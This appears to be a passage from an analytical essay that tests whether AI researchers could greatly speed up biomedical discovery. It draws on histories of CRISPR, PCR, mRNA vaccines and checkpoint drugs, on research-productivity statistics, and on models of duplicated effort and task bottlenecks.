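Park and colleagues found that disruptiveness also declined among Nobel-winning papers and papers in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. An increase in mediocre papers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although missing references could affect the scores of old prize-winning papers too.

The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has lengthened, which could mean that breakthroughs have become either rarer or more common. Committees may be reaching further back because recent work is weaker than older work. But because the number of prizes is fixed, the wait would also grow if science were producing more discoveries that deserve a prize.

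One way to tell these apart would be to ask scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from different decades without considering when the awards came. The comparisons would still favour older discoveries, because discoveries take time to be recognised.

### Have researchers used up the easy discoveries?

The simplest explanation for falling research productivity is that scientists make the easiest discoveries first. A 19th-century microbiologist could identify the cause of a major disease with a microscope and a culture dish, while many well-equipped laboratories have still not fully explained Alzheimer's.

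Park and colleagues doubt that disruptiveness fell because easy discoveries ran out. It fell in every broad field they studied, and different fields seem unlikely to run out at the same time. This argument is much weaker if missing references and longer reference lists caused part of the decline, since those would affect many fields at once.

If easy discoveries are running out, AI researchers will face the same hard problems as human researchers. A million of them could still make faster progress than today's scientists, but each would achieve less than an equally capable researcher did in 1950. The faster they worked, the sooner they would use up the discoveries within reach. Estimating how quickly the returns would diminish requires mathematical models.

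Greater intelligence might also make some hard discoveries easy. The historical data cannot show how large this effect would be, because the number of researchers has grown but no generation of them has been far more intelligent than the ones before. This is the biggest limit on using the past to judge Amodei's second premise. The evidence counts against the idea that more researchers of the usual kind would multiply breakthroughs, but we can infer much less from it about the effect of more intelligent ones.

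### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different explanation in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has to learn more before it can add anything. According to Bloom and colleagues, Jones found that inventors' age at first patent was rising and that research teams were growing. Scientists cope by training for longer and specialising more narrowly, and then need collaborators to cover what they have not learned.

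This explanation is the most favourable to AI. An AI system can absorb far more literature than any person, and once one copy has the knowledge, every other copy has it too. It could also connect findings from distant specialities. Park and colleagues link falling disruptiveness to scientists' use of a narrower range of earlier work, and an AI system with a broad memory might reverse that narrowing. Amodei similarly believes that hundreds of discoveries could be made by connecting existing knowledge.

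A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose scientists retire at 65 and now begin original work at 35, rather than at 25 as they once did. Their productive careers have shrunk from 40 years to 30, so removing the extra training would raise each scientist's lifetime output by a third. Suppose also that narrow specialisation means four people now do what one did before. Removing both burdens would raise research productivity by a factor of about five, while research productivity in the US economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that training time alone explains little of that fall, and that most of AI's advantage would have to come from replacing large teams of specialists.

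Machine learning provides some evidence that the burden of knowledge is not the only obstacle to faster progress. Much of the field's literature is recent, so newcomers should have less to learn. Yet in a study that Clancy describes, the number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold and progress did not visibly accelerate. Harder problems are a more plausible explanation than longer training, although some of the newcomers may have duplicated one another's work.

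Reading more also helps only if the literature is reliable. Scannell suggests that most published biomedical findings may be false, irrelevant or both. An AI system that had read everything would still need experiments to find out which results to believe.

### Worse incentives

Researchers may also have become less productive because they have less reason to attempt the most valuable work. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may do more "defensive" research, which protects their market position without producing much that is new.

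Scannell describes a similar problem in drug development. A company can patent a new molecule, so it has a good reason to pay for chemistry. A better laboratory model of a disease is harder to profit from, because once it has led to a treatment that works in patients, competitors can pursue the same approach without paying for the model. As of 2018, companies were testing about 1,500 cancer compounds in people, chosen using laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

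If this explanation is right, it matters less how clever AI researchers are than who directs them and what those people want. AI systems have no careers to protect, so a funder could assign thousands of them to risky projects, but a drug company could also assign them to design more patentable molecules for the same inadequate tests. Scannell, drawing largely on assessments from 2021, expected AI's near-term effect on the industry's productivity to be modest because AI had made the most progress in chemistry, which was seldom the step holding drug development back.

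## Could CRISPR and other inventions have been made years earlier?

Statistics on past research are little help in predicting what greater intelligence would achieve. The histories of particular inventions are more informative. The first here is CRISPR, Amodei's main example of avoidable delay. The aim is to identify what was missing during each long delay, whether an idea, data, a tool, money or other people's belief. Better thinking can supply an idea, and perhaps improve the judgement of editors and funders, but it cannot supply missing data, such as a DNA sequence that nobody has read.

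### CRISPR, 1987 to 2013

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino of Osaka University found a new type of repeated sequence while studying a gene called *iap* in the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of CRISPR*. The same short piece of DNA appeared several times, separated by "spacers" that all differed from one another, but Ishino's group attached little importance to the pattern.

The geneticist Eric Lander tells most of the later history in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student at the University of Alicante, found a similar pattern in a salt-loving microbe from a nearby marsh and reported it in 1993. He then came across Ishino's paper and reasoned that two such distantly related microbes would share the pattern only if it did something important. By 2000 he had found it in 20 microbes. Others soon noticed a set of genes, now called *cas* genes,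 beside the repeats. Biologists wrongly suggested, mostly without evidence, that the system repaired DNA or regulated genes.

In August 2003 Mojica tried to work out what CRISPR does by pasting its spacers, one at a time, into the search program BLAST. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had grown. This time a spacer from one strain of *E. coli* matched a virus that infects many other strains but not that one. Within a week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Of the 88 that resembled any known sequence, two thirds matched viruses or plasmids, pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. Mojica concluded that CRISPR was an immune system that stored a record of past infections. AI agents now run searches like his on a much larger scale.

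Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, two of them without sending it to reviewers, and it did not appear until February 2005. A French defence ministry laboratory had reached the same conclusion from plague bacteria. Its paper also received four rejections and appeared a month after Mojica's.

Experimental proof came in 2007 from Philippe Horvath, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues at Danisco, a food company whose yogurt and cheese cultures often caught viral infections. They exposed bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their own spacers. The bacteria needed a gene now called *cas9* to resist infection.

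In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer of Northwestern University showed that CRISPR attacks DNA, and predicted that it could be used to edit genomes outside bacteria. They applied for a patent but lacked the experiments to support it. Their bacterium had nine *cas* genes, too many to rebuild the system in a test tube. Danisco's bacterium had a simpler system, but biologists still had to work out its parts. In 2010 Sylvain Moineau's group showed exactly where the Cas9 protein cuts. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and colleagues reported a second RNA that the system needs, which they had found with next-generation sequencing.

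In 2012, two groups combined purified Cas9 with its RNAs and cut DNA at places they had chosen, one led by Virginijus Siksnys in Vilnius and the other by Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna. In January 2013, Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute and George Church of Harvard each reported editing genes in human cells.

The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how much time cleverer people could have saved with the same data, tools and laboratories.

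| Wait | Years | What was missing | Years that thinking could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993, to Mojica's first report | 6 | Data | 0–1 |
| 1993–2003, to the link with viruses | 10 | Mostly data, partly an idea | 1–5 |
| 2003–2005, to publication | 1.5 | Editors' belief | 1 |
| 2005–2007, to proof of immunity | 2 | Experiments | 0–1 |
| 2007–2012, to programmable cutting | 5 | Knowledge of the parts, and a tool to find one of them | 1–3 |
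| 2012–2013, to human cells | 0.5 | Laboratory work | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | | **3–11** |

The ten years before 2003 are the hardest to judge. Mojica's failed searches suggest that the matching virus sequences were not yet in the databases. Scientists published the first complete bacterial genome only in 1995. But a better theorist might have guessed that CRISPR was an immune system and tested the guess by infecting bacteria with viruses, as Danisco did later. Laboratories in the 1990s could have done that experiment.

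News of CRISPR spread slowly after 2008. Zhang, who was already working on gene editing, first heard about it in a talk in February 2011, more than two years after Marraffini and Sontheimer's prediction. An AI system that read the whole literature could have connected CRISPR to gene editing in 2008, which is the sort of gain Amodei has in mind. But an earlier start would soon have met another obstacle, because Charpentier and Vogel had not yet found the second RNA.

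The 25-year wait for CRISPR editing was less a failure of imagination than Amodei's description suggests. For most of those years nobody knew that CRISPR cut anything, and the idea of using it for editing came only three years after the 2005 papers. Biologists also had little reason to look for such a tool in 1987, because they didn't learn until the mid-1990s that cutting DNA at a chosen place makes editing much more efficient.

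If better thinking had saved 3 to 11 years, the 25 years would have been cut to 14 to 22, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.8 times. Amodei's virtual biologists would also run experiments, so they might have saved more. Only a handful of groups were studying CRISPR in the mid-2000s, and a hundred capable groups could have tested many guesses about its function at once.

Lander's account has critics. He headed the Broad Institute, which was in a patent fight over CRISPR, and Vence reports in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that Lander's article did not disclose this. The patents concern work done in 2012 and 2013, so the dispute has little effect on the estimates for earlier years.

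### PCR

PCR is a better example of an idea that came late. It copies a chosen stretch of DNA in repeated cycles. Heat separates the two strands, two short synthetic pieces of DNA called primers attach at either end of the target, and an enzyme called a polymerase builds the missing strands. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the biotechnology company Cetus, thought of it while driving in 1983.

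Biochemists isolated a DNA polymerase in the 1950s. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe, Har Gobind Khorana and colleagues described copying DNA with two primers, but they did not develop it into a general method. It would have been hard to use then, because designing primers requires knowing the sequence at both ends of the target, and practical DNA sequencing arrived only in 1977. Primers were also slow to make until DNA synthesis improved in 1981. A cleverer biochemist could therefore have developed a practical version of PCR perhaps two to six years before Mullis.

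In the first version of PCR, the heat destroyed the polymerase, so someone had to add more in every cycle. Biologists had described a heat-resistant polymerase from a hot-spring bacterium in 1976, but Cetus scientists didn't publish a version of PCR that used it until 1988.

### mRNA vaccines

By 1990 researchers could make mRNA in a test tube, and a group in Wisconsin had shown that mouse muscle would make a protein from injected mRNA. In 1993 French researchers used mRNA to provoke an immune response to influenza in mice. The first approved mRNA vaccines came 27 years later. Two of the main obstacles were that the mRNA caused inflammation and that the body destroyed most of it before it could enter cells.

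Katalin Karikó of the University of Pennsylvania spent the 1990s trying to turn mRNA into a treatment. Funders repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and the university demoted her in 1995. She later worked with the immunologist Drew Weissman to find out why the immune system reacted to mRNA. They suspected that the immune system could tell foreign RNA from our own partly because ours contains many chemically altered building blocks. In 2005 they reported that the inflammatory reaction largely disappeared when they replaced one building block, uridine, with altered forms such as pseudouridine.

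Chemists had known about pseudouridine since the 1950s, so someone could have tried substituting it for uridine in RNA much earlier. But the reason to try it emerged only between 2001 and 2004, when immunologists identified several of the sensors that detect RNA. With steady funding and a lucky guess, Karikó might have made her discovery about five years sooner.

An earlier answer would not necessarily have led to earlier vaccines, because researchers still needed a way to get the mRNA into cells. The vaccines carry it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that protect the mRNA and help it enter cells. Chemists developed these particles largely to deliver drugs based on RNA interference, a gene-silencing process discovered in 1998. They made and tested many lipids to find ones that were effective and safe, and US regulators approved the first RNA interference drug in 2018. Better theory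 might have reduced the number of candidates, but researchers would still have had to test them in animals and people.

The COVID-19 pandemic then brought money and urgency. The two vaccines approved in 2020 used altered mRNA and prevented about 95 percent of cases in their trials. CureVac's vaccine, which used unaltered mRNA, prevented 48 percent in a 2021 trial. New variants and a low dose may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that Karikó and Weissman's discovery mattered.

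Karikó's case supports Amodei's complaint that a lack of funding and other backing delays promising work, but it is weaker evidence for his claim that a shortage of talent limits progress. She already had the talent, and funders with better judgement would probably have saved more time than another gifted researcher would have.

### Immune checkpoint drugs

Amodei's list also includes the link between the immune system and cancer, and checkpoint drugs are the best-known result of that discovery. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected cells and some cancer cells, have a surface protein called CTLA-4 that acts as a brake, stopping them from multiplying indefinitely. Checkpoint drugs block brakes like this one so that T cells can keep attacking a tumour.

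Pierre Golstein's group in Marseille isolated the gene for CTLA-4 in 1988, as James Allison recounts in *Immune Checkpoint Blockade in Cancer Therapy* (2018), his Nobel lecture. Many immunologists assumed that the protein helped switch T cells on, because it closely resembled another protein that did. To test this, they needed an antibody that would stick to CTLA-4 and block it.

Max Krummel joined Allison's laboratory at Berkeley in 1989 to work on the problem. Krummel writes in *A brief history of checkpoint blockade* that he didn't have a reliable molecule that bound to CTLA-4 until the summer of 1994. Experiments then showed that CTLA-4 was a brake on the immune response, and Allison suggested, almost in passing, that they try blocking it in mice with cancer. In one experiment, nine of the ten treated mice were fine after six weeks and all the untreated ones had died, according to MD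 Anderson, the cancer centre where Allison now works.

| Stage | Dates | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| From the gene to its function | 1988–1994 | No antibody to test it with |
| To published cures in mice | 1994–1996 | Experiments |
| To a company that would make the drug | 1996–1998 | Disbelief and a rival patent |
| To the first patients | 1998–2000 | Making and testing a human antibody |
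| To approval | 2000–2011 | Clinical trials |

Today's AI tools for designing antibodies might have saved Allison up to about six of the 23 years. Krummel's account suggests that most of the saving would have come at the start. If an AI system had designed a working antibody from the gene sequence in 1989, Allison's laboratory might have learned what CTLA-4 does up to five years earlier. For the later antibody, which became the drug, even an instant design would have saved little more than a year, because the biotechnology company Medarex needed only 466 days to get from an important early step in the laboratory to the first test in people, PharmaVoice reports. The six-year estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone else would have been ready to act on the results.

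In the 1990s, Allison offered his antibody to CTLA-4 to 12 companies over two years and none wanted it, according to MD Anderson. Earlier immunotherapies had disappointed, and a company that turned down every cancer immunotherapy offered to it in those years would usually have been right. Bristol-Myers Squibb also held a patent on another antibody to CTLA-4. A small company eventually licensed the work but tried to make a different kind of drug, and the project stalled until Medarex took over in 1998.

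The trial designers also made a clearer error in thinking. Doctors usually judged cancer drugs by whether tumours had shrunk after about three months, and counted new growth as failure. That makes sense for chemotherapy, which attacks the tumour directly. With the CTLA-4 antibody, some patients' tumours grew before they shrank, so an early trial looked like a failure. Allison's group had described the same delay in mice in 1996. If the trial designers had taken the mouse results seriously, they could have planned for late responses, which might have saved two or three years.

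The second major brake, PD-1, has a similar history. Tasuku Honjo of Kyoto University identified it in 1992, according to The Clinical Times, and the first drug to block it won US approval in 2014. Merck had acquired that drug, now called Keytruda, as a minor part of a $41 billion takeover. PharmaVoice writes that Merck gave it low priority and reportedly marked it for sale. Merck became interested again after Bristol Myers moved its CTLA-4 drug into late-stage trials. By 2024, doctors had treated 2.5 million people with Keytruda.

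Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics PhD and co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The checkpoint drugs mostly support this, although some barriers were bad decisions that cleverer people might have avoided. AI would have helped with those only if companies and trial designers had followed its advice.

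### Were they repeat inventors?

As further evidence that talent sets the pace, Amodei says that the same people often make more than one major discovery. Allison, Zhang and Church fit this pattern. Before his work on CTLA-4, Allison had identified the protein that T cells use to recognise their targets. Zhang had helped to develop optogenetics, and Church had helped to invent next-generation sequencing. But Mullis, Karikó and Weissman are each known for one pivotal invention.

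The list of 37 pivotal inventions names 55 people, and only Frederick Sanger appears twice, once for sequencing proteins and once for sequencing DNA. This undercounts repeat inventors, because the list names only a few people for each invention and leaves out those people's less important inventions. Gerd Binnig, for example, appears only once, although he also shared a Nobel Prize for an earlier microscope.

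Even one repeat is more than luck alone would normally produce. If 56 places on the list had been filled at random from 100,000 equally able scientists, we would expect about 0.015 repeats. So inventors differ from other scientists in ability, position or both, as the stable *Q* factor in scientists' careers also suggests. But "often the same people repeatedly" overstates how common repeats are among inventions of this importance.

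The early work on CRISPR came mostly from people with no great reputation. Lander notes that Mojica, Horvath, Marraffini and several others did it near the start of their careers, in some cases before they were 30, and often far from the leading centres of research. Established inventors such as Church arrived at the end, when the problem was clearly important. Recognising and finishing a promising project may therefore take a different skill from finding one that nobody else has noticed, and Amodei's argument requires AI to be good at both.

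### Were the projects small?

The inventions themselves were cheap. Mojica turned to computer searches because his university could give him little money or laboratory space. John van der Oost, a Dutch microbiologist who first programmed CRISPR to attack a chosen virus, paid for the work with a grant for something else. Krummel was a doctoral student. The Prostate Cancer Foundation's *Pushing the Frontiers* describes how the charity gave Allison's laboratory an early grant after hearing him speak in 1997.

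Cheap projects can still depend on expensive earlier work. Mojica's week of searching would have been useless without public databases that many other laboratories had spent years filling. His budget doesn't reflect the cost of producing BLAST or the sequences because he could use both for free.

The treatments required large investments. Bristol Myers bought Medarex for $2.4 billion in 2009, and Merck's chief executive said in 2024 that the company had spent $46 billion on developing Keytruda, including its many later trials. Amodei is right that ingenuity mattered more than money during invention. But his fourth premise, that new treatments follow once the inventions exist, depends on companies being willing to spend sums like these.

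### Multiple discovery

Several of these discoveries had more than one discoverer. Allison and Jeff Bluestone of the University of Chicago each presented evidence that CTLA-4 is a brake at the same conference in July 1994. Earlier, Allison had competed to isolate the genes for the T-cell receptor, but other groups did it first.

Separate groups made several of the CRISPR discoveries within months of each other. Mojica's paper linking CRISPR to viruses appeared in February 2005, followed by the French defence laboratory's in March and Alexander Bolotin's in September. Siksnys submitted his paper on programmable cutting on 6 April 2012, two months before Charpentier and Doudna submitted theirs. *Cell* rejected his within six days, so theirs came out first, on 28 June. Zhang submitted his paper on using CRISPR in human cells on 5 October, and Church submitted his three weeks later. Three more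 groups had published related results by the end of January 2013.

The gap between the first and second teams to make a discovery is a rough measure of how much time the first team saved everyone else. If Charpentier and Doudna had never met, Siksnys's paper would still have appeared on 4 September 2012, about ten weeks after theirs. The delay would have been somewhat longer than ten weeks, because Charpentier and Doudna also joined the two RNAs into a single guide, which made the system simpler to use. Church's group built on that idea. Even so, another genius in the field in 2012 would have sped up CRISPR's development by months at most.

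The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people are likely to see the next step. He thought that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if they had not stopped when they saw a rival's paper. Krummel describes a similar case from Allison's laboratory in *Big breakthrough tragic timing*. While one of Krummel's colleagues was away for cancer surgery, two other laboratories finished and published the project she had started.

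Merton still saw a role for genius. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists, about 30 in total, also made independently. On this view, a genius does the work of many able people. A million AI geniuses would then do the work of an even larger number of able researchers, but they would run into the same limits if the necessary knowledge was missing.

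Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that simple chance could produce almost the same numbers. Imagine 1,000 ripe apples on a tree and 1,000 people who each reach for one at random in the dark. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1:

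| Hands on the apple | Apples, by chance | Merton and Barber's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |

In this model, more than a third of the apples stay on the tree, so multiple discovery does not mean that every discovery was inevitable. Doubling the number of people would raise the number of apples picked from 632 to 865, a gain of 37 percent. But even an unlimited number of people could pick only 1,000, or 1.6 times the original 632. For a tenfold gain, new apples would have to ripen much faster, which in science means that each discovery would have to make others possible.

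The model also assumes that all discoveries are equally easy to make. If some are too hard for any human researcher, adding more human researchers would never produce them, but more intelligent AI systems might. Merton and Barber's data cannot show how many such discoveries there are, because they include only discoveries that someone made.

### Discoveries that nobody was racing to make

Races like those of 2012 happen when many people already know that a problem is important. A defender of Amodei could reply that the ingredients of a discovery can be available for years before anyone sees a use for them. Two-primer copying was described in the literature 12 years before Mullis thought of PCR. Chemists had known about pseudouridine for about half a century before Karikó and Weissman put it into mRNA. People had seen microbes through microscopes about two centuries before germ theory.

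One more genius would have sped up progress much more in these neglected areas than in crowded ones. If one group would take ten years on average to solve a problem, adding a second equally good group cuts the expected wait to five. If ten such groups are already working on it, the expected wait is one year, and an eleventh saves about a month. AIs doing research would therefore speed up progress most by spreading out over problems that people ignore, although they would first have to recognise which were worth solving.

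How many such opportunities are there now? Suppose pivotal inventions arrive at a steady rate, each some years after it first became possible. The number that are overdue at any moment is then

overdue inventions = inventions per year × average avoidable delay in years

If one invention arrives every two years and the average delay is the 3 to 11 years estimated for CRISPR, between two and six would be overdue. At Amodei's rate of one a year, 3 to 11 would be overdue. Both ranges are far below the hundreds he believes could already have been made. For 200 to be overdue at one a year, the average avoidable delay would have to be 200 years. Germ theory may have been delayed that long, at a time when very few people did research, but none of the modern cases was delayed nearly as long.

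This calculation covers only inventions that people eventually make. Hundreds of others could be possible today but so far from how biologists think that nobody would find them for centuries. A partial test would be to train an AI system only on papers published before 1983 and see whether it proposes PCR. Success would show that AI can spot an overdue invention, and its other proposals might include some that people still haven't tried.

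## What would millions of AI researchers do to the discovery rate in theory?

No field has ever gained a hundred times as many researchers, or far more able ones, within a few years, so economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to estimate the effect. Their estimates range from a modest speedup to more than a century of progress in ten years. They disagree most about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

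### More researchers or better ones

Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve, and an idea is pivotal if it lies at least three standard deviations above the average. About one idea in 740 qualifies. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the number of pivotal ideas. If the average quality rises by one standard deviation instead, the same threshold is only two standard deviations above the new average, and about one idea in 44 qualifies, roughly 17 times as many as before.

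The advantage of quality over quantity grows as pivotal ideas become rarer:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Ideas above it now | After average quality rises by one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 times |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 times |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 times |

This is a strong argument for geniuses over more people of ordinary ability, but the standard deviation here measures the spread between ideas, which is much wider than the spread between researchers. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, luck causes most of the variation between papers, so raising the average paper by one standard deviation would require making every physicist as able as today's top 1 percent. Raising every physicist's ability by one standard deviation would produce just under four times as many pivotal ideas.

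The calculation also assumes that ideas stay as varied as before, which may not be true of a million copies of one AI system. If the ideas are less varied, an AI workforce could be better than human researchers on average and still produce fewer breakthroughs per attempt. If average quality rises by one standard deviation but the spread shrinks by a third, the threshold is again three standard deviations away, measured by the new spread, and the gain disappears. If the spread halves, pivotal ideas become about 43 times rarer than at the start.

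### Duplicated effort

When more people work on a subject, some of them do the same work. Economists usually describe this with the formula

rate of discovery = α × *S*^λ

where *S* is the number of researchers, α is a constant and λ measures how much of their work overlaps. If λ is 1, nobody duplicates anything and twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate. For a tenfold rate, the number of researchers has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/λ).

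The formula also gives a rough estimate for Amodei's million AI systems. If each were as capable as a typical researcher but ten times as fast, together they would do the work of 10 million people. Adding them to the roughly 500,000 life-science researchers in the United States would make total effort 21 times what it is now. At a hundred times human speed, it would be 201 times.

| λ | Researchers needed for a tenfold rate | Gain from a million AIs at 10 times human speed | Gain at 100 times human speed |
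|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 21 times | 201 times |
| 0.75 | 22 times as many | 10 times | 53 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times as many | 5 times | 14 times |

Nobody has measured λ well, because when discoveries per researcher fall, it is hard to tell whether researchers are duplicating work or the remaining problems are harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75, a value taken from Bloom and colleagues, who also assumed it. The paper cites evidence from Charles Jones and John Williams that λ is above 0.5.

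MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) for a higher λ. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so as a field grows, its new recruits are less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication to this decline. AI systems would avoid it because the millionth copy is as able as the first, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect their λ to be closer to 1. But identical copies might duplicate one another's work more than people do. The literature supports a λ of about 0.5 to 1. For most of that range, a million AI systems could raise the discovery rate tenfold if they had everything else they needed.

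A fixed λ overstates the gains from adding researchers if the supply of possible discoveries is limited. In Price's apple-picking model, the 37 percent gain from doubling the number of people corresponds to a λ of about 0.45, and each further doubling would produce a smaller percentage gain.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Adding researchers helps less if they can do only part of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist who also proposed the burden of knowledge, builds a model around this limit. He borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei and calculates them. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, including AI. The result depends on three quantities:

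- **γ** is the share of tasks that machines can do, from 0 to 1.
- **M** is how productive the machines are, on average, at those tasks.
- **θ** is the strength of the bottlenecks. It is always negative in this model, and the further below zero it is, the more the worst-performed tasks hold back the rest.

The rate of progress is a kind of average across tasks:

rate of progress = *k* × (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

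Here *r* is the amount of each task that gets done, and *k* is a constant that reflects the current state of the field. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and doing one task very well can make up for doing another badly. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the smaller values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-performed task counts. Amodei's air force with too few planes is an example of this.

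If every task starts at level 1 and AI becomes infinitely good at half of them, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average only rises to 2 because the other half are still at level 1. Benjamin Jones (2026) made this point about bottlenecks in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed.

The full model gives a higher figure than 2, because a laboratory can also move its money. The most that AI could achieve follows in four steps:

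1. Start at cost parity, where AI does its share γ of the tasks at the same cost as people would. Set the budget, the amount of each task done and the rate of progress all equal to 1.
2. Let M rise without limit, so that AI's tasks cost nothing. The laboratory can now spend its whole budget on the remaining share, 1 − γ, and each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − γ) times as much effort as before.
3. AI's tasks drop out of the average, because an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. That leaves [(1 − γ) × (1/(1 − γ))^θ]^(1/θ).
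4. This simplifies to (1 − γ)^−(1 + 1/|θ|), where |θ| is θ without its minus sign.

If AI can do half the tasks and θ is −1, the ceiling is a fourfold gain (0.5^−2). Moving the money doubles progress, and removing half the bottlenecks doubles it again. Under the strictest bottlenecks, only the first doubling remains, and a tenfold gain requires AI to do 90 percent of the tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at θ = −0.5 | Ceiling at θ = −1 | Ceiling under the strictest bottlenecks |
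|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 64 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| **Share needed for a tenfold gain** | **54%** | **68%** | **90%** |

Most of the possible gain comes well before AI is infinitely good. If AI does half the tasks and θ is −1, AI that is 10 times as cost-effective as people multiplies the rate of progress by 2.3. The multiplier rises to 3.3 when AI is 100 times as cost-effective, and to 3.8 at 1,000 times. By then, making AI smarter adds very little compared with giving it more of the tasks.

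### What the model implies for biology

Benjamin Jones mostly works with shares of spending, which are easier to observe than shares of tasks. The two shares are equal at cost parity, so the same formula applies. In rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If AI made everything in that third infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1. If AI could do this for only half of that third, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

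AI would add much more by taking over human work. If machines became infinitely productive and AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, the ceiling would be 4 times. If AI took over 90 percent, it would be 225 times. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over slightly more than half of those tasks. This agrees with the 68 percent in the table, which also counts the third of spending that already goes to machines and materials.

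These larger figures assume that the existing equipment also becomes infinitely productive. In biology, that would have to include microscopes, chemicals and laboratory animals. If AI instead does all the human work for free, but the other third of spending buys no more than before, the formula gives a ceiling of 9 times at θ = −1 and 3 times under the strictest bottlenecks. Even replacing all human researchers would therefore not quite produce Amodei's tenfold gain. If half of the human work is at the laboratory bench and people still have to do it, the ceilings fall to 2.25 and 1.5 times.

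Funders could make up some of the difference. The rate of progress in the model is proportional to the budget, so a 2.25-fold speedup would become tenfold if spending rose to about 4.4 times its current level. For the NIH, that would mean roughly $210 billion a year instead of $47 billion. This assumes that the price of laboratory work would not rise with demand and that the extra projects would not duplicate one another.

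How much weight these results deserve depends mainly on θ. Benjamin Jones relies on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they found that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they covered, and about −1 in the typical field. But they estimated θ from how the abilities of people in a team combine, not from what happens when a machine takes over a task. A weak co-author and a slow experiment could hold back a project to different degrees.

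He also points to tools that already far surpass human abilities. Statistical software does in seconds calculations that would take a person a lifetime. He sees no sign that economics has advanced at anything like that rate, though he admits that the rate is hard to measure. AlphaFold solved an important problem in drug design, but many experimental steps remain between knowing a protein's shape and having a medicine.

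The share of biological research that AI could do is even less certain. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring it field by field but gives no estimate for biology. His worked example is PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 tasks. The best system in 2025 scored 21 percent. If AI were infinitely productive at that share of research, the speedup would be at most 1.6 times at θ = −1. The figure is a poor guide to biology today, because AI has improved a great deal since then and machine-learning research doesn't require a laboratory bench.

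The share would be large for Amodei's virtual biologist, which also directs people and controls robots. If the robots were cheap and reliable, AI could take over much of the bench work, and a tenfold gain would be well within the model's limits. If people still did the bench work under AI's direction, the bench work would remain a bottleneck, however good the instructions were.

A second set of bottlenecks limits how much discoveries improve health. A person needs a working heart, brain and lungs, so a cure for every cancer would still leave them vulnerable to other diseases. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Ten times as many discoveries would add much less than ten times as many years of life if most of them concerned the same few diseases. This is a problem for Amodei's fourth premise, that the rest of medicine will keep up.

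### Many projects at once, or one long chain

None of these formulas separates throughput, the number of discoveries a field makes each year, from delay, the time each discovery takes. Amodei's forecast depends on this distinction.

Suppose biologists run 100 independent projects at a time, each lasting five years, and one in 20 leads to a pivotal invention. Twenty projects finish each year and produce one such invention. If AI researchers made it possible to run 1,000 projects at a time, 200 would eventually finish each year and produce ten inventions. Each project would still take five years, so the extra inventions would start to arrive only in the sixth year. The first decade would bring 55 pivotal inventions in total, compared with 10 at the old rate and 100 if the tenfold rate had begun at once.

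Suppose five discoveries have to come one after another. Each takes six months of thinking and 18 months of experiments, so the chain takes ten years. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the chain would still take seven and a half years, a speedup of only a third. Adding a million researchers would not shorten it further unless they found a way to do the experiments faster or skip some.

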